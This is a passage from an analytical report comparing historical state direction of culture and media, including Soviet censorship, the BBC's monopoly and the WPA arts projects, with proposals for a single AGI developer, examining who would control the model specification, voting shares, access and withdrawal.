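Specialists could sometimes bargain with the state. In *Creative Union* (2006), Kiril Tomoff shows from archives that the composers' union kept a fair amount of control over musical life because party officials needed experts to judge music. State patronage also produced work that people still value, such as Shostakovich's Fifth Symphony and Eisenstein's film *Alexander Nevsky*, though officials suppressed other works by both men.

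The level of repression changed with the leadership. EBSCO describes the decades after Stalin as alternating between thaws and repression, with socialist realism as official policy throughout. In 1962, with Khrushchev's personal approval, *Novy Mir* published Alexander Solzhenitsyn's story of a day in a labour camp. Twelve years later the government expelled him from the country.

Some writers published abroad, as Pasternak had. Andrei Sinyavsky did so under a false name and stood trial for it in 1966. A passage about him from *The Nation*, reprinted in Berfrois' *Russian philanthropists have heeded the cautionary tale of Mikhail Khodorkovsky*, mentions two advantages of censorship that its critics often overlook. It could spare writers the humiliation of failing in the market, and it encouraged readers to read with great care. But these were small compensations. Akhmatova, Pasternak and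 Osip Mandelstam produced brilliant work in private, Any points out, but had no platform from which to teach younger writers.

### From directing authors to directing a model

These cases can be compared to AI only by analogy, because no government has yet directed its country's only frontier developer. The three governments were also dictatorships, and much of their control depended on fear of prison or death. A single developer in a democracy wouldn't start with the power to imprison or kill people.

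The cases are better evidence about state direction than about having a single producer. The Soviet Union had several state publishers, which sometimes competed for the same books, and Nazi Germany had many private publishers. In that respect, both were more like today's China, where many AI companies work under one content law, than like a country with a single national AI laboratory.

A Soviet censor's decision about a finished work usually affected one author, while a rule in a model specification or system prompt can affect every answer the model gives from then on. Controlling authors also takes far more people than changing a model, which a small team could do. Golovskoy repeats an unofficial estimate that Glavlit had about 70,000 censors, which may be much too high. Even a fraction of that number would include some who disagreed with their orders or ignored them. One Glavlit official,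 for example, sold banned foreign publications on the black market instead of destroying them. A small team would leave fewer places for someone like Marshak to protect unusual work.

Pasternak could send his novel abroad because he had written it before anybody refused it. When a model leaves something out of an answer, there is usually no complete version for anyone to smuggle out. An employee could leak the specification or the weights of an earlier version, but that would take more planning. A developer that replaced a model could also remove the old one more thoroughly than Glavlit removed L'vov's books, because people who use a chatbot online don't have their own copy of it.

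Everyone who bought the 1941 folk-song collection got the same verses, so one expert who knew the originals could have told all its readers what was wrong. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, who normally sees it alone and can't easily tell whether an omission comes from a rule, chance or the way she asked. Soviet readers also knew about the censorship and could read with suspicion, whereas someone whose chatbot has just helped with a tax form may trust it more than those readers trusted *Pravda*.

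However, outsiders can test a model much more thoroughly than anyone could test Glavlit. Glavlit's list of forbidden information was secret, and a novelist couldn't submit the same book a thousand times with one detail changed. A tester can do roughly that with a chatbot in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues, for example, changed only the cities and governments in their requests. This advantage would shrink if the developer banned such tests, or recognised the testers and gave them better answers than everyone else.

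Lysenko's case also suggests that if scientists come to rely on a single AI system to propose theories and check results, an official doctrine built into it could mislead many laboratories at once. The doctrine would probably last longest in subjects where mistakes take years to show. Soviet biology recovered partly because geneticists in other countries had kept working, and Soviet farmers could plant hybrid maize that Americans had already developed. Under a worldwide AI monopoly, scientists everywhere might all rely on the same system.

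## Have democracies run a single cultural producer without directing it?

Britain had free elections and a competitive press, but for about thirty years it had only one domestic broadcaster. The BBC's monopoly lasted from 1922 until commercial television began in September 1955, and in radio it lasted until 1973. The BBC is probably the closest democratic precedent for a national AI developer, since one institution decided most of what people heard on the air. Ministers had the legal power to dictate its programmes and seldom used it openly, but they often got what they wanted anyway.

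### Charter, licence fee and reserve powers

The BBC began as a private company owned by radio manufacturers. *The Birth of Broadcasting* (Briggs, 1961) credits this company, not the government, with giving the BBC its reputation for public service and impartiality. A committee under Lord Crawford recommended replacing it with a public corporation, which took over on 1 January 1927. According to *British Broadcasting* (Coase, 1950), a ten-year royal charter named five governors and the first director-general, John Reith. The governors served five-year terms and could be reappointed, in practice by the government of the day. Crawford's committee had wanted them to be independent people of good judgement, not delegates from music, science or industry.

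Every household with a radio paid ten shillings a year for a licence. The Post Office kept 12.5% for collecting the money. The BBC got 90% of the remainder from the first million licences, 80% from the second million, 70% from the third and 60% from any others. If three million households paid, the BBC would receive £1.05 million of the £1.5 million collected. The BBC didn't have to please advertisers, and its income rose as more people bought radios. But the government set the fee and the BBC's share, and could change both.

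The BBC also needed an operating licence from the Postmaster-General, the minister responsible for broadcasting. He approved its wavelengths and hours, and could take over its stations in an emergency. Any government department could require it to transmit a message, and the Postmaster-General could forbid it in writing to broadcast a particular item or class of material. He told the corporation at the outset to avoid political, industrial and religious controversy, and lifted this ban "experimentally" a little over a year later. The BBC was a monopoly because the minister chose not to license other broadcasters, which neither the charter nor the licence required.

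### The General Strike

The first serious test came in May 1926, while the BBC was still a company. A general strike stopped most newspapers, and the government and the Trades Union Congress each published an emergency paper. BBC bulletins became a crucial source of news, according to the Modern Records Centre at the University of Warwick. Winston Churchill, then chancellor, wanted the government to take over the BBC, but the cabinet decided against it. *Immovable object, irresistible force*, a study of Churchill's quarrels with Reith, describes Reith as a profound conservative who nonetheless resisted Churchill's attempts to use broadcasting for his own political ends.

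During the General Strike, the BBC read out statements from the unions as well as the government, but it kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air. openDemocracy's *General Strike to Corbyn* recounts that Reith refused to broadcast a conciliatory message from the Archbishop of Canterbury, although the BBC had carried the Catholic archbishop's condemnation of the strike. The BBC did not broadcast the message until 11 May, the day before the strike ended. Reith wrote in his diary that ministers wanted to be able to say they had not commandeered the BBC, but "they know that they can trust us not to be really impartial".

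openDemocracy concludes that the BBC kept its official independence on the understanding that it would broadly serve the government's objectives. This may be too sweeping, because the unions' side did reach listeners, but Reith's diary is hard to explain away.

### Who could speak in the 1930s

The BBC took advice on political talks from the party whips, the MPs who enforce party discipline in Parliament. In September 1933, David Lloyd George, Churchill and Austen Chamberlain protested that the BBC had left them out of a new series. The Manawatu Standard (1933) reports that the BBC's chairman blamed a lack of space. The three politicians replied that he was setting a precedent for excluding anyone the party leaders had not nominated.

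The BBC refused Churchill airtime to talk about India and, later, to attack the appeasement of Germany. Ian Fraser, a BBC governor in that period, admitted in Parliament in 1946 that the refusal over appeasement had been "very wrong". Coase thought the BBC would have been less likely to refuse if Churchill could have applied to another broadcaster.

Ministers publicly defended the BBC's freedom. When an MP asked for foreign-affairs talks to match government policy, the Postmaster-General, Kingsley Wood, answered that this would go against a Commons resolution of February 1933, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. But the government also made requests in private. In September 1938 the Foreign Office objected to a talk on the Czechoslovak crisis by the MP Harold Nicolson, and he gave a harmless one instead.

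It was often unclear who had made a decision. Colonel Josiah Wedgwood, a Labour MP, was due to broadcast a talk on 24 February 1938, four days after Anthony Eden resigned as foreign secretary, but the BBC cancelled it. The Postmaster-General denied giving any instructions. Wedgwood said he would rather be censored by a minister than by officials who did not answer to the Commons (Hansard (1938)). His argument was good, because MPs can at least question a minister who bans a broadcast.

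During the Second World War, the British government explicitly controlled BBC news. MOI Digital's *B.B.C. News Arrangements*, a memorandum for the Ministry of Information's policy committee, describes checking every news item with the relevant government department. It also calls for full and interesting bulletins, because listeners could compare them with newspapers and foreign stations. So even in wartime, outside sources put some limit on what the only domestic broadcaster could leave out.

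### A letter about the hydrogen bomb

In late 1954 a BBC radio producer, Nesta Pain, was planning a programme about the hydrogen bomb, just as the government was preparing to announce that Britain would build one. *Low Conspiracy?* (Goodwin, 2005) reconstructs the episode from the BBC's archives. In December the Postmaster-General, Lord De La Warr, asked to see the script of any programme about nuclear weapons in advance, and mentioned the clause in the BBC's licence that let him issue directions.

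The BBC's chairman, Sir Alexander Cadogan, replied in January that accepting such guidance, except on security, would mean abdicating the governors' responsibilities. The same day, BBC managers recorded that they would broadcast nothing about atomic weapons in the meantime. In February the defence minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed filing both letters and keeping in touch informally, so that the two sides could exchange views "without hampering documents". Cadogan agreed. The government had got the silence it wanted without issuing an order, but anyone who later read only the formal letters would have seen a chairman defending his independence.

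Goodwin also points out that later historians found several successful pre-war interventions that Briggs's official history doesn't mention. The BBC has looked less independent as more of the archives have opened, and there may be other cases that nobody wrote down.

### Vetting the staff

MI5, the domestic security service, helped decide whom the BBC employed. Reynolds's *The vetting files* describes how this worked, using the BBC's records. A BBC executive began meeting the head of MI5 in 1933 to exchange information about communists. Under a formal agreement in 1935, MI5 checked all new staff except "personnel such as charwomen".

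BBC recruiters chose a candidate and one or two reserves, and told them only that "formalities" remained. If MI5 objected to the first choice, the job went to a reserve. In principle, the BBC never hired anyone MI5 put in its worst category, which was for people MI5 thought should not have a direct opportunity to influence programmes. For decades the BBC flatly denied that it vetted people politically.

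In the early 1960s MI5 wanted to vet fewer BBC jobs, but the BBC's director-general, Hugh Greene, argued for more vetting, to keep out "subversives". Even when ministers don't control a producer, its managers can still share the government's fears.

A BBC official calculated in 1979 that vetting had excluded only 22 people over a recent two-year period, out of thousands checked. But an exclusion matters more when there is only one employer. During the BBC's monopoly, someone MI5 had barred had no other British broadcaster to work for. The BBC rejected Tom Archer for staff jobs from 1979 onwards, apparently because a close relative had allegedly joined a far-left party, but by then it had commercial rivals, and he worked for them instead. He eventually returned to the BBC and became controller of its factual programmes in 2008.

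### Reith's defence and Coase's reply

Reith told the Crawford committee that a monopoly was efficient and prevented stations from interfering with one another. Above all, he thought a monopoly was "essential ethically", because only a single authority could maintain one standard throughout the country. He wanted to bring the best of human knowledge into as many homes as possible. He kept Sunday programmes solemn and thought broadcasters could do without jokes about drunkenness or mothers-in-law. When critics complained that the BBC gave people what it thought they needed, he replied that few people knew what they wanted and very few knew what they needed.

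This policy could work only if listeners had no other stations to choose from. Before the war, many of them listened to Radio Luxembourg on Sundays, a commercial station broadcasting from abroad, and the BBC tried to hinder such stations.

Coase examined the arguments for the monopoly but did not say whether Britain should end it. Wavelengths were scarce, so a central authority might have to allocate them. But allocating wavelengths, running stations and making programmes are separate jobs, and American regulators did only the first. The same distinction underlies the idea of having a central body approve AI training runs while several companies build the models.

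*The Times* warned that dividing the licence fee would replace one strong corporation with several weak ones. Coase answered that nobody would call Oxford weak just because it received less than all British universities combined. *The Economist* had already proposed a way to share the money among three broadcasters. Each might get a guaranteed quarter of every fee, and each listener would choose which one received the last quarter. A company that every listener chose would have twice the income of one that nobody chose, but the unpopular company could still make programmes.

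Coase thought Reith's moral argument followed logically from its assumptions, which he called totalitarian or close to it. They required a central body to decide what people ought to hear. He also doubted that the BBC could be impartial, since someone had to decide which issues and views deserved attention. A single broadcaster would have its own bias, which listeners might find harder to detect than the biases of several competing stations.

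Frederick Ogilvie, who succeeded Reith as director-general, came to a similar view. In a letter to *The Times* in 1946, he said governments would be the only possible losers from competition, because they could control the BBC at will while it looked independent. Ogilvie had run the BBC mostly during the war, when official control was tightest, so his experience may not be typical of peacetime.

### Beveridge and a minority of one

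In 1949 the Labour government appointed a committee on broadcasting under Lord Beveridge, an architect of the welfare state. According to The National Archives' *Broadcasting Committee (1949-1950)*, it met 62 times in private and took oral evidence at 42 of those meetings. According to Terramedia's summary, its report supported the broadcasting monopoly and opposed advertising. Monoskop's *Beveridge Committee* says the committee also made a hundred recommendations for making broadcasting less monopolistic, most of which were quietly ignored.

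Selwyn Lloyd, a Conservative MP, was the only member who refused to sign. Monoskop's *Selwyn Lloyd* says a trip to the United States for the committee persuaded him that bad programmes were much less likely to drive out good ones than the BBC's supporters feared. In his minority report he objected to "compulsory uplift" and proposed a commission to oversee commercial services alongside the BBC. The Spectator (1951) suggested that inertia might explain why none of his colleagues joined him.

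The Conservatives returned to power in October 1951, and Lloyd's dissent became the rallying point for a campaign. The new government proposed allowing some competition in television, and noted in its 1952 memorandum, *Broadcasting*, that the BBC's licences had not in themselves created the monopoly. In the House of Lords, Reith compared the proposal to the introduction of smallpox and the Black Death to England. Parliament passed the Television Act in 1954. Coase's arguments may have had less influence on this outcome than backbench MPs and companies that hoped to profit from advertising. Wilson (1961) describes their campaign in *Pressure Group*.

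### What a rival changed

Commercial television (ITV) opened in London in September 1955. Within about two years, viewers who could receive both channels spent most of their viewing time on ITV. ITV's news service questioned politicians more sharply than the BBC had. In 1958 the ITV company Granada covered a by-election in Rochdale, although the BBC had by custom kept election campaigns out of its news.

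A rule against discussing any subject that Parliament would debate within the next fortnight also ended. The BBC had followed it since 1944. The government made it a formal order in 1955, then suspended it at the end of 1956. Competition probably helped end the rule, but many politicians and journalists also found it absurd.

The government kept its legal powers. It appointed the members of the authority that supervised ITV and could give that authority orders much like those it could give the BBC. During the Suez crisis of 1956, it put a Foreign Office liaison officer in the BBC's overseas service and threatened to cut the service's budget. In 1965, the BBC showed senior officials *The War Game*, a film about a nuclear attack on Britain, and then decided not to broadcast it. Cinemas showed the film and it won an Academy Award, but British television did not show it until 1985.

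Vetting also outlasted the BBC's monopoly by three decades. The BBC cut it back sharply only after *The Observer* exposed it in August 1985, so investigative reporting did more to end it than a second broadcaster had. Having several broadcasters also made no difference in 1988, when the home secretary banned both the BBC and its commercial rivals from broadcasting the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin and several other Northern Irish organisations.

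Competition did prove hard to reverse. A later committee of inquiry strongly criticised ITV's programmes, but its terms of reference ruled out a return to monopoly, according to *The Future of Sound Radio and Television in the UK* (1962).

### Artists on the American payroll

In the 1930s the United States government employed artists without having a monopoly. From 1935 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which gave jobs to the unemployed, paid thousands of actors, writers, musicians and painters, while Broadway, Hollywood and commercial publishers continued to operate. The WPA's Federal Theatre Project, led by the drama professor Hallie Flanagan, employed more than 12,000 people at its height. Harry Hopkins, who ran the WPA, promised a "free, adult, uncensored" theatre.

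He did not keep this promise for long. In January 1936 the project was rehearsing a documentary play about Italy's invasion of Ethiopia when the WPA banned it from portraying foreign heads of state without the State Department's approval. The play never opened to the public, and the project's New York director, Elmer Rice, resigned.

In June 1937 the WPA postponed all new productions just before the opening of *The Cradle Will Rock*, a pro-union musical, and guards closed the theatre. Orson Welles and John Houseman, who were staging it, rented another theatre, and the actors sang from seats in the audience because their union had forbidden them to appear on stage. The musical later had a commercial run. The WPA blamed budget cuts, which were real, so it is hard to be sure the order was political.

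The project also staged work that private companies avoided. In October 1936 it opened *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's play about an American dictatorship, in more than a dozen cities on the same night. MGM had dropped its planned film version earlier that year.

The separate Federal Writers' Project produced guidebooks to the states. Its Massachusetts guide gave 14 lines to the Boston Tea Party and 41 to Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom the state had executed after a disputed trial. The governor demanded that those responsible lose their jobs. But the project's writers could publish elsewhere. Richard Wright worked for it while writing fiction, and the commercial publisher Harper brought out his first book in 1938.

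In 1938 a House committee investigating "un-American" activities accused the theatre project of spreading communism. When Flanagan mentioned the Elizabethan playwright Christopher Marlowe, one congressman asked whether Marlowe was a communist. Congress then closed the project through its next relief bill, which barred spending on it after 30 June 1939. Many members also wanted to weaken President Roosevelt's New Deal, so their objections to the plays may have been partly a pretext. The Writers' Project survived until 1943 with sponsorship from the states.

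Congress's vote ended a great deal of free or cheap theatre and put thousands of people out of work, but private companies could still stage the same plays. If the federal project had been the country's only theatre producer, the vote would have shut down all of its theatre.

### Comparing the historical cases

The table covers the historical cases in which governments funded or tried to direct culture, science or news. The last column is a rough judgement of how far each producer could act against the government's wishes.

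| Case | Producers | Who appointed the leaders | Source of money | Right to leave or publish elsewhere | Openness about rules | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet literature, from 1932 | Several state publishers, one writers' union | Communist Party | State and sales | Almost none at home; risky abroad | Doctrine public, banned list secret | Very low |
| Soviet genetics, 1948–64 | Several institutes | Party and ministries | State | A few found refuge in physics institutes | Doctrine public | Very low |
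| Soviet physics, late 1940s | Several institutes | Party and ministries | State | Almost none | Mostly unwritten | Some in research |
| German arts, 1933–45 | Many, mostly private | Private owners; Goebbels controlled the chambers | Mostly sales | Only by emigrating | Membership rules public, decisions arbitrary | Very low |
| Chinese model works, from 1966 | A few state companies | Party leaders | State | Only underground | Artistic formula public | Very low |
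| Peruvian media, 1990s | Many, mostly private | Owners | Audiences, advertisers and bribes | Yes | Deals secret | Low, with exceptions |
| Ukrainian television, 1999 | Several | State or private owners | Mixed | Yes, to other channels | Mostly informal | Varied with ownership |
| BBC, 1927–55 | One | Government chose the governors | Licence fee | In print, but not on another British station | Charter public; vetting and informal pressure secret | Moderate |
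| BBC television after 1955 | Two services at first | Government chose the governors | Licence fee | Yes, to ITV | Charter public; vetting secret until 1985 | Moderate, somewhat higher in news |
| Federal Theatre Project, 1935–39 | One federal project beside private theatres | WPA | Votes of Congress | Yes | Some orders public, motives unclear | Moderate until closure |
| Federal Writers' Project, 1935–43 | One federal project beside private publishers | WPA | Congress; later also the states | Yes | Partly public | Moderate |

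The number of producers is a poor guide to their independence. Nazi Germany had many private publishers and Britain had one broadcaster, yet the BBC was far freer than the German publishers. The more independent producers generally worked where people could publish elsewhere without fear of prison. The BBC's funding also did not depend on a yearly political vote, which probably helps explain why it outlasted the Federal Theatre Project. Published rules helped less than one might expect, because British ministers could ignore them and make their wishes known privately. Soviet physics had almost none of these advantages but still kept some freedom, apparently because it had powerful protectors.

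These eleven cases cannot establish what causes independence. They are well-known episodes rather than a random sample, and several come from the same country. The BBC and the American projects also operated in countries with elections, courts and a free press, which may have protected them more than any charter or funding rule did. A government that copied the BBC's charter in a country without these protections might get a very different institution.

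## Who would decide what the model says under the main single-developer proposals?

The proposals for a single AI developer cover who would pay for the project and who else could train large models, but they contain much less about who would decide how the finished model answers a question about abortion or a disputed border. The BBC's charter and licence, by contrast, named who appointed its governors and which minister could give it orders.

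### Which plans would create a monopoly?

The most exclusive plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, setting aside the question of whether it was politically feasible. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, so its specification would apply to every advanced model. The countries that signed up would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks.

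William MacAskill's Intelsat-style project would have a monopoly within its member countries, but only over the largest models. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan, a company would need permission to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and would have to accept checks that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so companies could use fifty times as much computing power without permission. However, the project could change the limit, and the treaty doesn't list such a change as a major decision. The US might therefore be able to lower the limit with its own votes and bring smaller rival models under the project's control.

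Belfield's own plan, a partnership between the US, its allies and leading companies, would not ban rivals. If a pilot went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership, which could pass them on after training its next model. Other developers could build on the partnership's models or train smaller ones. Belfield expects a new generation every year or two, so rivals would probably stay about that far behind. He also worries that imposing one approach to pretraining on everyone could have unintended consequences.

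In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long contracts and give the work a high priority for supplies. Although the recommendation invokes the Manhattan Project, it would not require a monopoly, because several competing developers could receive the money. It contains nothing about merging them or about how their models should behave.

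Hastings-Woodhouse starts from a more extreme situation, in which the US government has already put AGI development into one project under its direct control. How the government would do this is less clear. Barnett and Scher say more research is needed on how a national project could bring in other developers, at home and abroad.

Plans for a "CERN for AI", named after Europe's particle-physics laboratory, vary so much that one cannot tell from the name whether a plan would exclude other developers. Belfield distinguishes versions for AI in general, for socially useful AI and for AI safety, and only some of these would train frontier models. In February 2025 the European Commission promised €20 billion for very large data centres called AI gigafactories, and compared the scheme to a CERN for AI. Researchers and companies would use the centres to train their own models. That November the Commission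 launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and expertise for scientific uses of AI. Neither scheme would stop anyone else from building a frontier model, and the gigafactories could increase the number of developers.

Three of the plans are detailed enough to compare point by point:

| | Forethought: Intelsat-style project | Belfield: allied partnership | Hastings-Woodhouse: centralised US project |
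|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and eight allies as founders; other countries and very large companies can buy shares | US, allied democracies, and AI and chip companies | US government |
| Votes | In proportion to equity, with 52% for the US | Probably none; the US decides after consulting the others | An expert board votes on safety |
| Who writes the model specification | Not named, but constraints on it need two thirds of the votes | Not covered | Not covered |
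| Who gets access | Members, with restricted access for other countries that keep to the rules | Users in member countries, directly or through licensed organisations | Covered only for use inside the project |
| Are rivals banned? | Only above the computing limit, without approval | No, but they may not get the newest chips | Possibly in effect, through control of chips |
| How a member leaves | No exit clause | By withdrawing | Doesn't arise |

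### Votes in the Intelsat-style plan

The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) divides the equity as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
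|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it hasn't attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. These countries share half of the 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population.

MacAskill regrets that this leaves most of the world underrepresented, but he doubts that the US would accept less. The nine founding countries have roughly 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. If every country were in good standing, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the equity. It would have to buy shares to get a board seat, because seats go to countries that have made more than 1% of the investment.

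Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority. The US has a majority by itself. The other shareholders together have 48%, so they can't pass anything without the US.

Constraints on the model specification need two thirds of the votes, as do other major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights. The US and the other founders have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. Suppose China joined, as MacAskill would encourage it to, and bought the whole 23% on offer. The founders could still pass a rule that the model must discuss the Tiananmen massacre openly, even if every country in good standing sided with China. But if the eight smaller founders held equal shares and one of them did not support the rule, support would fall to about 65% and the rule would fail.

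Under the draft treaty, though, the US could get the extra 14⅔ percentage points of the vote it needs from any voting countries, not just the founders. It could therefore pass a constraint that all eight other founders opposed, if enough later buyers or countries in good standing supported it.

Companies make the US position stronger. They can buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no vote, so every voting country's share of the vote rises. If companies hold *c*% of the equity, the US share of the vote is 52/(100 − *c*). For the US to have two thirds by itself,

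52/(100 − *c*) ≥ 2/3, which means *c* ≥ 22.

| Equity held by companies | US share of the vote | Extra equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 14⅔ points |
| 13% | 52/87, or about 60% | 6 points |
| 22% | 52/78, or two thirds | None |
| 23% | 52/77, or about 67.5% | None |

The last row may also apply on the project's first day, because the 23% would go on sale in stages. If unsold shares carried no vote, the US would start with 52 of the 77 votes, and it alone could set the first constraints on the specification. The treaty also doesn't make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and many of these countries wouldn't be members. If their shares carried no vote either, the US would have two thirds of the votes once companies held only 12%.

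The sale of shares to American companies could give the American government control of the specification. The plan's summary would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries, to agree to major decisions. The US would have to persuade five other founders however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a constraint. The draft treaty omits this condition, so only votes would count. MacAskill warns that many of the details are probably wrong, so he may have overlooked the condition, but it matters more than the exact percentages.

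### Who would write the specification?

After members had agreed on constraints, somebody would still have to write the many detailed instructions that make up a specification. MacAskill's plan doesn't name an author, but the project's contractor, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would presumably write most of them. Members would need two thirds of the votes to choose the contractor. These companies already have views about how a model should behave, so members would partly be choosing a specification when they chose a contractor.

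Instructions too minor to count as constraints would apparently be ordinary decisions, which the US could make alone. It could be hard to tell which instructions are constraints. The treaty gives one example of a constraint, that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. If the US wanted the project's model to do the same, other members might call that loyalty to one country, while American officials might call it a matter of style. The treaty doesn't assign anyone to settle such a dispute.

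The two-thirds rule may also block protections that most members want. A ban on political slant would itself be a constraint, so the US could block it with its 52% of the votes, as could any other group of countries with more than a third. If the members couldn't agree on a ban, the contractor and the US would not be bound by one.

A rule against loyalty to one country would also not cover subjects that embarrass several members at once. The Five Eyes countries, for example, might all prefer a chatbot that is vague about their surveillance programmes. The treaty has no rule about political viewpoints. It does say that AGI should improve people's reasoning and help protect individual rights, and it includes a commitment not to use AI for persecution. A court or a board might one day interpret these phrases as giving people a right to balanced answers.

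Belfield considers several ways for his partnership to vote, including unanimity, one vote per country, and extra votes for members that pay more. He thinks all of these risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. More probably, the US would decide, and the other members would have a right to be notified and consulted. Allies and companies would make their agreements before joining, so a government that cared about the model's political neutrality would have its best chance of securing it then, while the US still needed its money or chips.

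Belfield wants oversight by Congress and the courts to guard against misuse by the people in charge. He also argues that a partnership would have to explain its decisions to more people than a secret national project would. This might expose an obviously partisan specification, at least if allied officials saw it. But he doesn't discuss who would write the specification.

For a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal authority to stop the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Staff would have to make a case for safety at several points, including before pretraining and before post-training, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

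One possible template is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. If Congress copied this arrangement and defined a supermajority as two thirds, four of the five members would have to agree, so the president's party couldn't approve a model without at least one vote from outside it.

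That would be a real check, but Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board's authority to technical safety as far as possible, to avoid giving a few experts too much power. A model that praised the president could be technically safe, leaving the board no clear ground for rejecting it. She considers the wider danger of concentrated power serious but leaves it to other work, and she doesn't assign the specification to anyone. Unless Congress assigned it, the project's managers would probably write it, and they would answer to the executive branch.

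### Who could use the model?

A single developer also decides who can use its model at all. In MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access over the internet, while the project would shut other countries out of all AI-related trade. This would put pressure on governments, but it would also harm ordinary people, who would lose the model when their government broke the rules. Many of them might live under governments that already censor the domestic alternatives.

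Deciding which countries are in good standing also counts as a major decision, so it would require American votes. A country that quarrelled with the US over something else might worry about losing access, even though the treaty lists only unauthorized training and aggression against members as reasons for losing it.

Belfield describes two ways to distribute a model. The partnership could run it centrally and let users in every member country connect to it, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model for local purposes. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under guard. Inspectors would check that no licensee copied the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous.

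The second option allows more pluralism. If inspectors looked only for dangerous capabilities, a Dutch licensee and a Japanese one could give their versions different specifications without Washington's permission. Someone who disliked one version might be able to use the other. But a government could slant its own country's version, and every version would have the same gaps from the shared pretraining data.

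### How could a member leave?

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give a year's notice. In practice governments do leave treaties, but a founder that left this one would lose its ability to buy frontier chips from the other members, and possibly its good standing. It would have great difficulty building its own model.

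MacAskill worries more about the US leaving the project or taking it over. Half the computing power would be on American territory, and a US government that had just obtained AGI might decide it no longer needed partners. He therefore wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the data centres. He admits the US might refuse, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips.

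If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, would encode the decryption key as the value of a polynomial at zero and give each founder a different point on the curve. The polynomial would have degree five, so any six points would determine it exactly, while five would leave every value at zero equally possible.

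These arrangements could make it harder for one country to seize the model, but they give the others little say in its everyday answers. Once six founders had unlocked the weights to run a public service, whoever controlled the system prompt could change the model's answers without asking for anybody's part of the key. The other founders could shut down the data centres, but few governments would do that over a slanted answer about tax policy.

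In Belfield's partnership, allies and companies could always withdraw, and they would influence decisions mainly by threatening to do so. How much influence this gave them would depend on their alternatives. The computing clusters would be in the US, protected by American security agencies, so an ally that left would leave without the machines and probably without the model weights. Belfield considers a rival project that combines Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and French or Scandinavian electricity. He sees this very much as a second choice, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the US for defence against China.

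Allies would have more bargaining power before the project existed. MacAskill suggests that a few democracies form a coalition and then negotiate with the US as a group. They could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to close their markets to American AI. He acknowledges that such threats now seem very unlikely, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is near and that they could lose all control over it.

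### The 1946 plans for atomic energy

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In March 1946 the US State Department published a report by a committee led by Dean Acheson and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal. The consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police countries that ran their own enrichment plants. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mines, run the dangerous plants itself and license safer work to individual countries. It would spread its plants around the world, so that a country that seized the plants on its territory would not get them all and other countries would have warning.

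MacAskill's plan similarly spreads its facilities, in this case data centres, across several countries and separates dangerous work from ordinary work. That separation suits atomic energy better than AI. A hospital can use radioactive isotopes without owning an enrichment plant, but the same AI model might both help design a weapon and answer questions about history. A monopoly set up to control weapons design would therefore also gain influence over the answers about history, unless someone else ran the public service.

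In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised plan that added punishments for violators and allowed no country to veto them. The US would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and refused to give up its veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report that broadly followed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

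Enforcement is one of the major decisions under MacAskill's treaty, so the other members couldn't penalise the US for breaking the rules unless the US voted for it. Baruch had a similar worry about the Soviet veto in 1946, when he proposed international control of nuclear energy. Governments eventually settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects national programmes and promotes peaceful uses but doesn't own the world's dangerous nuclear plants.

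### CERN

Twelve European countries set up CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build separately. Each member has one vote in CERN's council, although richer members pay more. Most decisions need a simple majority and some need two thirds. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Members can leave, as Yugoslavia did in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983.

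CERN has never had a monopoly on particle physics. Fermilab, near Chicago, discovered the top quark in 1995, and physicists have always been able to work at other laboratories. Inside CERN, two rival teams with different detectors, ATLAS and CMS, both found evidence of the Higgs boson, which they announced together in 2012. So the best-known example of an international science project supports shared spending much more clearly than it supports a single producer.

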